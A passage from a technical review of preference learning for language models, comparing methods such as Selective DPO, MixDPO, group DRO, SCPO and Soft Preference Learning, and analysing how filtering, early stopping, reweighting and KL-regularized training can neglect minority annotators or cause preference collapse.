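Developers could remove comparisons that are learned late or never, and Gao and colleagues found that this improved DPO. They ranked comparisons by validation loss and trained only on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Presenting the easy comparisons in random order worked about as well as starting with the easiest, so the gain came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

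Gao and colleagues argue that hard comparisons exceed the model's capacity. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of comparisons did not prevent the drop in performance, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main cause. Larger models also benefited from more of the data. On a smaller dataset, Argilla-7K, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

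Pang, Zhu and colleagues reply in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) that hard comparisons are useful if the training method suits them. When two responses are similar, DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only on the easier comparisons. On the hardest ones (7,387 of about 61,000 in UltraFeedback), it trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, judged by GPT-4.1. Selective DPO is Gao and colleagues' method.

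| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | The same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on three of the four measures but worst on Arena-Hard. Selective DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO disappeared after adjustment for length, which fits Gao and colleagues' observation that Selective DPO tends to favor longer responses. MixDPO's benefit depended on treating few comparisons as hard. When Pang and colleagues extended its method for hard comparisons to about half of the data, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%.

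The two teams also define "hard" differently. Gao and colleagues call a comparison hard when a trained model predicts its label badly, whereas Pang and colleagues call it hard when a language model gave its two responses similar ratings. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps hardly differed between their easy and hard groups, so the two definitions pick out different comparisons. MixDPO's results therefore show that comparisons with similar ratings can be useful, but not that the labels Selective DPO removes would be.

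Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. They trained new reward models on about half of each of three datasets, keeping comparisons with low confidence, and accuracy fell on every one. Much of what a model learns clearly comes from easy comparisons, but the others may still have value for the people who supplied them.

### Whose judgments would be dropped?

Neither team checked whose judgments its method would drop or treat differently. They could not have done so with their data, because language models rated the responses in both UltraFeedback and Argilla-7K, leaving no human annotators to compare.

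Filtering by validation loss puts dissenters at greater risk, for the same reason that the small-loss assumption does in research on wrong labels. Among the 1,000 labels from Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, removing the hardest 28% would delete all of Carla's labels and nobody else's. Gao and colleagues removed 40% to 50% of their data in their main comparisons.

Gao and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to tell dissent from error. In the easiest comparisons, the rejected response had a gushing, childish tone, with giggles and bounces written into the text. In one of the hardest, the chosen response had a similar tone. The researchers think that label is probably a mistake, but an annotator who liked the style would have given the same label. Other comparisons close to the cutoff, which involved long arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino, were labeled correctly.

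Average win rates can also hide what a model loses when developers remove such data. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after Selective DPO, even though its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 more than doubled. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the lack of mathematical examples among the easy comparisons and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. A model could lose a minority's preferences in the same way, but no standard benchmark would reveal the loss, because a single judge scores all the answers.

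MixDPO might be gentler on contested pairs, because its second method does not directly lower the probability of the response that an annotator rejected. Training would support both responses if the data kept both Ana's and Carla's labels, but the minority's choice would still be missing if the data contained only one label per pair. PRISM and Community Alignment record who supplied each label, so researchers could calculate validation loss on them and compare how much of each annotator's data a given cutoff would remove.

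## Does early stopping help or harm rare annotators?

Stopping training early can have the same effect as removing hard comparisons, because the model never fits what it would have learned late. Some rare annotators, such as Dan, lose nothing, because the model learns their preferences from everyone else. A rare annotator who dissents can lose a lot if the model would later have learned to distinguish that person from the others. If the model could never have learned this, stopping early may help the dissenter slightly.

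### How developers decide when to stop

Most developers make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, as in *RLBFF* (2025). Others use a validation score to decide when to stop. Singhal and colleagues trained until accuracy on held-out comparisons stopped rising, which usually took one or two passes. When they ran five passes to study the training dynamics, held-out accuracy did not fall much.

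A broader test comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. *RewardBench 2* trained 120 reward models, varying the number of passes over the data, the learning rate, the base model and the data itself. Of the best models for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, eight had trained for two passes. A third pass brought no strong benefit. The paper also optimized policies against 17 of the reward models and found that extra passes did not in themselves make the policies worse.

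A second pass is therefore a reasonable choice for average performance. But the benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones, and its safety section deliberately leaves out subjective questions, so it can't show whether the second pass helped or hurt people who disagree with the majority.

The amount of training in one pass also depends on the size of the dataset. A group with 5% of the labels would supply about 1,360 comparisons in PRISM, but 200,000 of the 4 million that Command A's developers used. A single pass over those 200,000 may be enough for a model to learn the group's preferences.

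### How little a 5% group moves the score

If a group supplies 5% of the validation comparisons, pooled accuracy is

$$0.95 \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{others}} + 0.05 \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{group}}.$$

A one-point fall for the others cancels a 19-point rise for the group. The invented checkpoints below show how this can affect a stopping rule.

| Checkpoint | Others' accuracy | Group's accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
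|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 40% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 73.0% | 45% | 71.6% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 55% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 71.5% | 70% | 71.4% |

A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best pooled score would choose the second, where the model is less accurate than chance for the group. At the fourth checkpoint, the group's accuracy is 25 points higher and the pooled score is 0.2 points lower.

Measuring accuracy separately for the group would reveal the improvement, but a validation set of 2,000 comparisons would contain only 100 from the group. Accuracy on 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a developer who picked the best of many checkpoints for this group would be choosing partly based on noise.

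### The stereotype gap

*When majority rules, minority loses* analyzes what happens when training stops near a solution that serves only the majority. It splits the pooled loss into a majority part $L_1$ and a minority part $L_0$. A predictor is "stereotypical" if the gradient of $L_1$ is zero, so gradient descent on the majority's data alone would leave it unchanged. It is "representative" if the gradient of the pooled loss is zero. The stereotype gap is the distance between the two predictors.

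If the minority's influence is small enough, each stereotypical predictor $\hat\theta_1$ has exactly one representative partner $\hat\theta$ nearby, with

$$\|\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta\| \le \frac{4\tau}{\delta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is an upper limit on the gradient and curvature of the minority's loss, and $\delta$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's loss near its flat points. A smaller minority has a smaller $\tau$, which brings the two predictors closer together. The gradient between them is then small, so training can appear to have finished when it reaches the stereotypical predictor.

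The paper illustrates this with a model that has a single parameter $x$. The majority's loss is $x^2/2$ and the minority's is $0.01(x-1)^2/2$. The majority's loss is lowest at 0, the minority's at 1, and the pooled loss at 0.0099. Starting from −2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0. It then takes about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to 0.0099, even though that distance is about 200 times shorter than the distance from −2 to 0.

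The general result gives a minimum for this second phase:

$$t_{\text{catch-up}}-t_{\text{stereotype}} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, $\Lambda$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the pooled loss, and $\epsilon$ is the fraction of the gap that remains. The bound applies to training paths that the paper calls "unlucky", which pass through the stereotypical predictor. The bound does not depend on the minority's size, so it can't explain why models take longer to learn smaller groups.

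Reaching the representative predictor doesn't guarantee a good fit to the minority either. In the one-parameter example, the model ends 0.99 away from the minority's best value. A network with millions of parameters can treat the groups differently in more ways, so a small change in its parameters can matter more.

### What longer training did for a 3% minority

The paper measured the gap with a network trained to distinguish trucks from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs. Cars made up about 3% of the training images. The researchers first trained the network on the majority's loss alone, then on all the data. Over 30 runs, the network took an average of 469 further passes to settle at the representative predictor. The parameters moved by only 0.6% of their overall length.

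They also compared stopping rules based on accuracy on the training images.

| Start | Training stops when | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | pooled accuracy exceeds 99% | 100 |
| Random | minority accuracy exceeds 99% | 140 |
| Unlucky | minority accuracy exceeds 99% | 600 |

With a 3% minority, pooled accuracy can reach 99% while minority accuracy is only 67%. From a random start, training until the model also fit the minority took 40% longer than stopping based on pooled accuracy. From a deliberately unfavorable start, it took six times as many passes.

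In another experiment, the researchers cut one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to 500 images, about 1% of the data. ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, needed 164% more passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy on that class than to reach 90% overall. A much smaller network needed 275% more passes, and a larger one needed 90% more. Switching from plain gradient descent to AdamW, a common alternative, did not remove the delay, which was 342% for ResNet-18.

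The experiments support the idea that pooled accuracy reaches a target before minority accuracy does. The number of passes through the training data won't apply to most reward models, though, because these networks started without pretraining and saw the same examples many times.

### Fitting old labels and predicting new ones

A model can eventually fit a minority's training labels without getting much better at predicting that group's labels on new examples. *When majority rules, minority loses* also trained boosted decision trees to predict income from census data. The minority was high-income women, who made up about 3% of the training set.

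| Training time | Minority, training data | Minority, new data | Everyone, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 52.6% | 86.8% |
| 7.7 seconds | 67.3% | 60.0% | 86.8% |
| 38.0 seconds | 79.9% | 59.8% | 86.2% |
| 82.9 seconds | 85.3% | 59.6% | 85.8% |

After the second checkpoint, minority accuracy rose by another 18 points on the training data but did not improve on new data. A reward model with this pattern would learn Carla's recorded choices without getting better at predicting her future choices.

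Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the same problem and tested a remedy called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{i\in g}\big[\ell_i(\theta)\big].$$

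This training method requires a group label for each training example, but the finished model does not receive these labels. The researchers used three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples. In one, waterbirds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on new data for the group with the lowest accuracy.

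| Dataset | Ordinary, long training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, long training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With ordinary training, stopping early hurt the worst-off group on both image datasets and made almost no difference on MultiNLI. With group DRO, it helped that group on all three. Long training brought the worst-off group's accuracy on the training data to at least 99%, so its training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing left to correct. The poor results on new data came from overfitting. Stopping earlier limited the overfitting and left too little training to fix every error, so group DRO prioritized the worst-off group's errors.

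Strong regularization, which penalizes large parameters, had much the same effect on the image datasets. It gave worst-group accuracies of 84.6% and 86.7% when combined with group DRO, but only 21.3% and 37.8% with ordinary training. So early stopping and regularization helped the minority only when the training objective already prioritized that group.

Some later results count against stopping early. Tu and colleagues' language models kept improving on exceptions after overall accuracy had leveled off. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, the rare CIFAR-10 class caught up on new images as well as on training images, unlike the minority in the income data. The paper recommends longer training and larger networks, but warns that very large networks may rely more on shortcuts.

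### When stopping early spares the minority

The argument for training longer holds only if the model can eventually distinguish the minority. If dissent is hidden, as in the earlier 80/20 example, every step towards the best pooled fit makes the fit to the minority worse. Stopping at a score gap of 0.5 instead of 1.39 would lower the minority's log loss from 1.61 to 0.97 and raise the majority's somewhat, but the model would still rank the majority's response first. Early stopping matters more with majority-vote labels because the gap can then grow without limit.

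Group DRO would go further on such a pair and have the model rate the two responses equally, however long it trained. This is because the higher of the two groups' losses is smallest at a gap of 0, where both are 0.69. No other single score gives the worse-off group a lower loss, but the model would predict the preferences of the other 80% no better than chance.

A dataset can contain both annotators whose disagreement is hidden and a distinguishable minority. Stopping early would then protect the first group but halt the model's progress on the second, so no single checkpoint would suit both.

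### More training for small groups

Developers can weight small groups' labels more heavily instead of training longer on all the data. As Section 3 explained, when a model can fit every label, extra weight changes only how soon it learns those labels, so it helps most if training stops early.

In the *PAFO* experiments, too much extra training on the minority made the reward model fit the majority worse. Besides the test with five response styles, Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users whose preferences were different mixtures of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15 users who agreed least with the others. After two training passes, a reward model that could identify each user scored 70.3% for the minority and 89.3% for the majority. Further training on minority comparisons alone raised the minority score to 86.7% but lowered the majority score to 74.5%.

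PAFO is designed to keep part of the first change without the second. It starts from a model trained further on minority data and trains it again on everyone's comparisons. For each comparison, the model learns from the annotator's label and a target margin from a specialist model for that annotator's group. The final model doesn't need anyone's group as input.

PAFO scored 75.0% for the minority and 91.1% for the majority. When the majority's model set all the targets, the minority's score was only 71.3%, so the separate targets seem to matter. However, giving minority labels more weight reached 73.3% for the minority and 90.1% for the majority. The minority's scores come from 300 test comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so PAFO's advantage over this much simpler method is uncertain.

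Separate reward models for each group have a different weakness, because a small group's model learns from few labels and may estimate the group's reward badly. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority's results came close to the majority's.

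SharedRep-RLHF lets the groups share part of the reward model. It writes group $u$'s parameters as $\theta_u = Bw_u$, where the columns of $B$ represent traits learned from everyone's labels and $w_u$ is how much the group cares about each one. The small group's labels then only have to determine a few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of the group. The bound can't hold for arbitrarily small groups, because a group with no labels would leave $w_u$ undetermined.

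They tested both methods with simulated preferences. In the film review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority mostly wanted positive ones. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted brief answers and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the average minority score of the final policy. Training on the true rewards gave scores of 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

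| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate models did better when the minority was 15% or more, perhaps because the group then had enough labels of its own and the shared traits were a constraint. But the separate models also scored higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, so something besides the minority's size affected the results.

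### Less weight for strongly divergent judgments

Other methods reduce the influence of labels that contradict the majority too strongly. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapted reward models to seven countries in PRISM, using an existing "global" reward model to represent mainstream preferences. Their method, SCPO, first keeps only the comparisons in which the country's annotator disagreed with the global model. It then weights each one by

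$$w = \min\big(e^{(r_{\text{global}}(y_c)-r_{\text{global}}(y_r))/T},\; 1\big),$$

where $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls. At $T=1$, a label that the global model contradicts by one unit gets a weight of 0.37, and one that it contradicts by three units gets 0.05. The table gives average accuracy for an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The global model's accuracy in the last column would be zero by definition.

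| Further training on a country's comparisons | Accuracy on all comparisons | Accuracy where the country's label contradicts the global model |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All, less weight for divergent labels | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| All, more weight for divergent labels | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Disagreements only, equal weight | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Disagreements only, less weight for divergent labels | 62.7% | 40.6% |

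Training only on disagreements lowered overall accuracy to below chance, much as training only on minority data hurt PAFO's majority. Giving less weight to the most divergent labels fixed this, but on the full data the same weights lowered accuracy on both measures. With a newer reward model, Tülu 3, combining filtering and weighting gave slightly lower overall accuracy than ordinary training on all the country's comparisons (61.4% against 62.9%).

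Oh and colleagues worry that a model could become skewed towards extreme opinions, so they do not treat a higher figure in the last column as necessarily better. But a dissenter whose choices fall in that column is directly worse off when accuracy there is lower. If a developer applied these weights to the 1,000 example labels, with a global model that matched the original vote shares, Carla's share of the total weight would fall from 28% to 13%, and the best prediction for the long response would rise from 72% to 87%.

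Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, use the model's own training history instead of a separate global model. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, trains image generators on pairs of pictures. It calculates a label's margin $\ell$ with the current model and with running averages of earlier versions, then combines two quantities:

$$u = \underbrace{\big(1-\text{average of }\sigma(\rho\,\ell)\big)}_{\text{disagreement with the label}} \times \underbrace{\text{variance of }\ell}_{\text{instability}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+k u}.$$

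The constants $\rho$ and $k$ set how sharply the method reacts. The method also adjusts the loss so that the model learns labels with a low $u$ more confidently. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, labels with a higher $u$ were more likely to have been flipped.

Multiplying the two quantities could cause Adaptive-DPO to slow learning just as the model begins to fit a minority. With $\rho=k=1$, if the model steadily rejects a hidden minority's label, with margins of −1.4 and −1.3, the label keeps almost its full weight because the variance is tiny. But if the model is starting to learn a distinguishable minority's preference and the margin moves from −1.0 to 0.5, the label's weight falls to about 0.62.

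### Signal or noise?

The argument for reducing these weights is that wrong labels make the trained model worse. Zhang and colleagues flipped random preference labels before training an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 20% flipped, its score on ImageReward, an automatic measure of human preference, fell from 0.16 to 0.00, erasing about half of the gain from training. But random flips resemble careless mistakes more than consistent tastes, and a score meant to reflect general preferences would also fall if the model learned an unusual preference.

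Oh and colleagues add an argument from probability. Suppose 10% of labels are coin flips and the rest follow the global model's predicted probabilities. A label that the model gives a 40% probability then has a 12% chance of being a coin flip. At 5%, the chance is 53%, so it seems sensible to trust the label less.

This conclusion assumes there are no real dissenters. If a fifth of the careful annotators had the opposite preference and chose the unpopular response 95% of the time, the chance that the second label was a coin flip would be only 19%. Strong disagreement with the global model is therefore good evidence of error only where firm dissent is rare, and a developer can't tell from the global model's scores whether it is.

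Both papers acknowledge that some divergent labels reflect real preferences. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people a pair of fantasy pictures from their training data. Eighteen preferred the left picture, and seven preferred the right one, which the dataset had recorded as the winner.

Checking whether an annotator's other choices are consistent can help distinguish real disagreement from carelessness. SCPO and Adaptive-DPO don't do this because they set each comparison's weight separately. PRISM records which annotator made each choice, so researchers could use it to test a method that gives less weight to people who answer inconsistently, but not to those who consistently disagree with the majority.

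## Why can a policy ignore a minority that its reward model represents?

Even when a reward model represents a disagreement exactly, the policy trained with it can end up almost never giving the minority's answer. The reward model's scores reflect how many annotators prefer each response, but policy training maximizes those scores. The higher-scoring response can therefore make up a much larger share of the policy's outputs than of the annotators' votes.

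### From vote shares to answers

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. A perfectly fitted reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Let $q$ be the starting policy's probability of giving A, and $p$ the trained policy's. If these are the only two responses, the training objective from the first section becomes, apart from a constant,

$$J(p) = p\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

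It is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}.$$

The policy's log-odds are the starting policy's log-odds plus the annotators' log-odds divided by $\beta$. For a response $y$ with vote share $s_y$, this means

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, s_y^{1/\beta}.$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this for both RLHF and DPO. It gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the best policy gives A, the majority's response.

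| KL weight $\beta$ | Policy starts at 50% A | Starts at 80% A | Starts at 20% A | Starts at 1% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 85.7% | 27.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 93.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the policy starts out equally likely to give either response, it reproduces the 60/40 split at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the majority's response 98% of the time. Moving from 60/40 to 98/2 raises the average reward by 0.16 and the KL divergence by 0.59 nats. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so at $\beta = 1$ it rises by more than the reward does, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it rises by only 0.06, which is less than the gain in reward. With an 80/20 split and $\beta = 0.1$, the minority's response has a probability of about one in a million.

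No single value of $\beta$ makes the policy match the votes on every prompt. If the policy starts at 20% A, a $\beta$ of about 0.23 produces 60/40. If it starts at 80% A, no value does, because training can only raise A's share. The scale of the scores matters too, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization, which real training may not reach, so how close policies get to it has to be measured. The formula also assumes that the policy can set its probabilities on each prompt independently, whereas a real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that the formula applies only when the objective includes a KL penalty.

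### Preference collapse and the starting model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to cause collapse, because always giving the higher-scoring response maximizes the average reward. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives two responses equal probability, a 61/39 split in preferences leads the trained policy to give the majority's response about 99% of the time.

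Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the starting model. At $\beta = 1$, the policy's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the odds of the votes. If the starting model gives one response nearly all the probability, the trained policy does too, whatever the annotators want. This can also work against the majority, as the last column of the table shows.

To measure how strongly starting models favor one response over another, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under Llama-2-7B. One response was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. Differences in length may explain this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The result is also weaker evidence about opinions than about wording, because a model could recommend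 coffee and tea equally often, in hundreds of phrasings, even if two particular sentences had very different probabilities.

### A penalty that matches the votes

Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement for the KL penalty that would make the policy's probabilities equal the vote shares. Call the unknown term $R(\pi)$ and add it to the reward. At the best policy, every response $i$ must satisfy

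$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}.$$

If the policy matches the reward model's preferences, then $r_i = \ln \pi_i + \text{constant}$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\ln\pi + \text{constant}, \qquad R(\pi) = -\ln\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not affect which policy is best. The average of $-\ln\pi$ over the policy's own responses is its entropy, a measure of how varied those responses are. The solution is therefore to maximize average reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. This objective does not include the starting model, so the 60/40 pair gets 60/40 answers whichever model the policy started from.

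This objective also encourages gibberish when applied to free text, because almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. The small language model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344 when trained this way, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF (lower perplexity means more predictable text). One sample from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over.

The researchers therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only to responses that are likely enough under the starting model, and an ordinary KL penalty to the rest. It guarantees matching only for the first group, so a minority's preferred response can still be underrepresented if the starting model rarely produces it.

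They used 40% of a dataset of about 112,000 comparisons to train the reward models and another 40% to optimize both language models with PPO. They then generated two responses to each test prompt and measured the KL divergence between the relative probabilities the policy assigned to each response and those implied by the reward model. The table gives the results behind the paper's headline improvements of 29% and 41%.

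| Model and training | Mismatch with reward model | Average length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard, $\beta=1$ | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching, $\beta=1$ | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

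The Llama result is the cleaner test. Xiao and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by $\beta$ before computing the target, arguing that this can correct an imperfect reward model. If the scores were accurate, however, a pair on which annotators split 60/40 would have a target of 98/2 at $\beta = 0.1$, and a policy could match that target perfectly while neglecting the minority. At $\beta = 1$, OPT's mismatch fell by 24%, from 1.17 to 0.89.

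Even the Llama result leaves a large mismatch, and its responses became less varied, as measured by entropy, although the new term rewards entropy. The standard Llama policy had barely moved from its starting point (a KL divergence of 0.01), so its poor score is probably due more to the starting model than to over-optimization. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that collapse disproportionately affects underrepresented groups, but their experiments compared policies with a reward model and did not measure how well the policies fit any group.

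### Proportional representation

Slocum and colleagues treat this as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. If a policy's answers are like seats in a parliament, a 60/40 policy gives proportional representation, and a small $\beta$ gives the largest party almost every seat.

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs:

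$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards varied responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ penalizes responses that the starting model finds unlikely. Giving the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, changes the best policy to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, s_y^{1/\alpha}.$$

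At $\alpha = 1$, the vote shares enter unchanged, but the starting model still has some influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the majority's answer on the 60/40 pair 57% of the time if it starts out giving that answer 20% of the time, and 63% if it starts at 80%. Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove this influence, but it would also recover Xiao and colleagues' original objective, which produces gibberish.

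In experiments with Mistral-7B, Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as $\alpha$ approached 1 and values between 0.1 (ordinary DPO) and 1 worked best. They also had the models respond 32 times to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o mini rated how much each response agreed with the statement. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the model's stance varied more than with ordinary DPO. Sampling from the DPO model at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens, produced similar variety but less coherent text.

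With an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the policy's answers are still far from proportional to vote shares. This setting raises the shares to the fifth power, so a policy that started out giving two answers equally often would end up giving a 60% majority's answer 88% of the time. The political test measured how varied the model's answers were but didn't compare them with any population's opinions.

### Collapse by design

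GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective's best solution is often a policy with "mode collapse", meaning that it produces only one of several good kinds of answer. In those cases, better optimization would only bring the policy closer to collapse. People often attribute mode collapse to faulty optimization or too little exploration, but it can occur without either. The argument applies to any reward, including automatic checks of mathematical answers.

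At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that started with the same probability. When two responses have equal rewards, $\beta$ does not affect their relative probabilities. If annotators split evenly on a pair and the starting policy favors one response by 90 to 10, the best policy keeps that ratio at every value of $\beta$.

The researchers tested the equal-reward case by asking Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarding either answer equally. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model favored. The formula predicts that the starting ratio would survive, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2, and the course of training must have contributed as well.

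Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. Among responses whose original reward exceeds a threshold, it picks the one the starting model finds most likely, called the anchor $z$, and replaces the others' rewards with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

MARA's extra reward exactly offsets the starting model's preference among responses that pass the threshold, so the best policy gives them all the same probability. In many runs of the number task, MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On a 60/40 pair, the method would give a 50/50 split if both responses passed the threshold, which is more than the minority's 40% share. If only the majority's response passed, it would not help the minority.

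### What causes the collapse?

These accounts share the same formula for the best policy and differ mainly in which part of it they treat as the cause. Xiao and colleagues emphasize the starting model, Slocum and colleagues the KL penalty's double role, and GX-Chen and colleagues the combination of rewards, starting model and $\beta$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the goal of maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure this goal creates.

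This last account is the most convincing explanation of the majority's advantage, because weakening the KL penalty increases that advantage. A strong penalty instead preserves any imbalance the policy started with. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists overly strong penalties as a cause of mode collapse and restates the proof that removing the penalty causes it. Both can be true, because removing the penalty creates a new imbalance rather than preserving an old one.

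*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that KL regularization prevents collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every response with a nonzero starting probability keeps a nonzero probability. But that probability could be one in a million, so the policy might still almost never produce the responses a minority prefers.

The KL-penalized objective also doesn't always force a collapse. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a suitable reward can make the best policy match a target with two separate peaks. To match the vote shares $s_y$, that reward would be $\beta\ln\big(s_y/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, which gives 60/40 answers for any $\beta$ and any starting policy that can produce both responses. The collapse comes from fitting Bradley-Terry scores to predict votes and then maximizing them with a small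 $\beta$.

### When one clear answer is better

A policy that always gives the majority's answer can satisfy more users than one that gives each answer in proportion to its support. If users are split 60/40 between two answers and the policy can't tell who is asking, choosing at random in those proportions gives users the answer they prefer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always giving the majority's answer raises the overall rate to 60%, but the minority's rate falls from 40% to zero.

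A clear default is easiest to justify when the question has a correct answer or when annotators disagree out of carelessness. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Slocum and colleagues add that favoring the majority can filter out random labeling errors, as a majority vote does.

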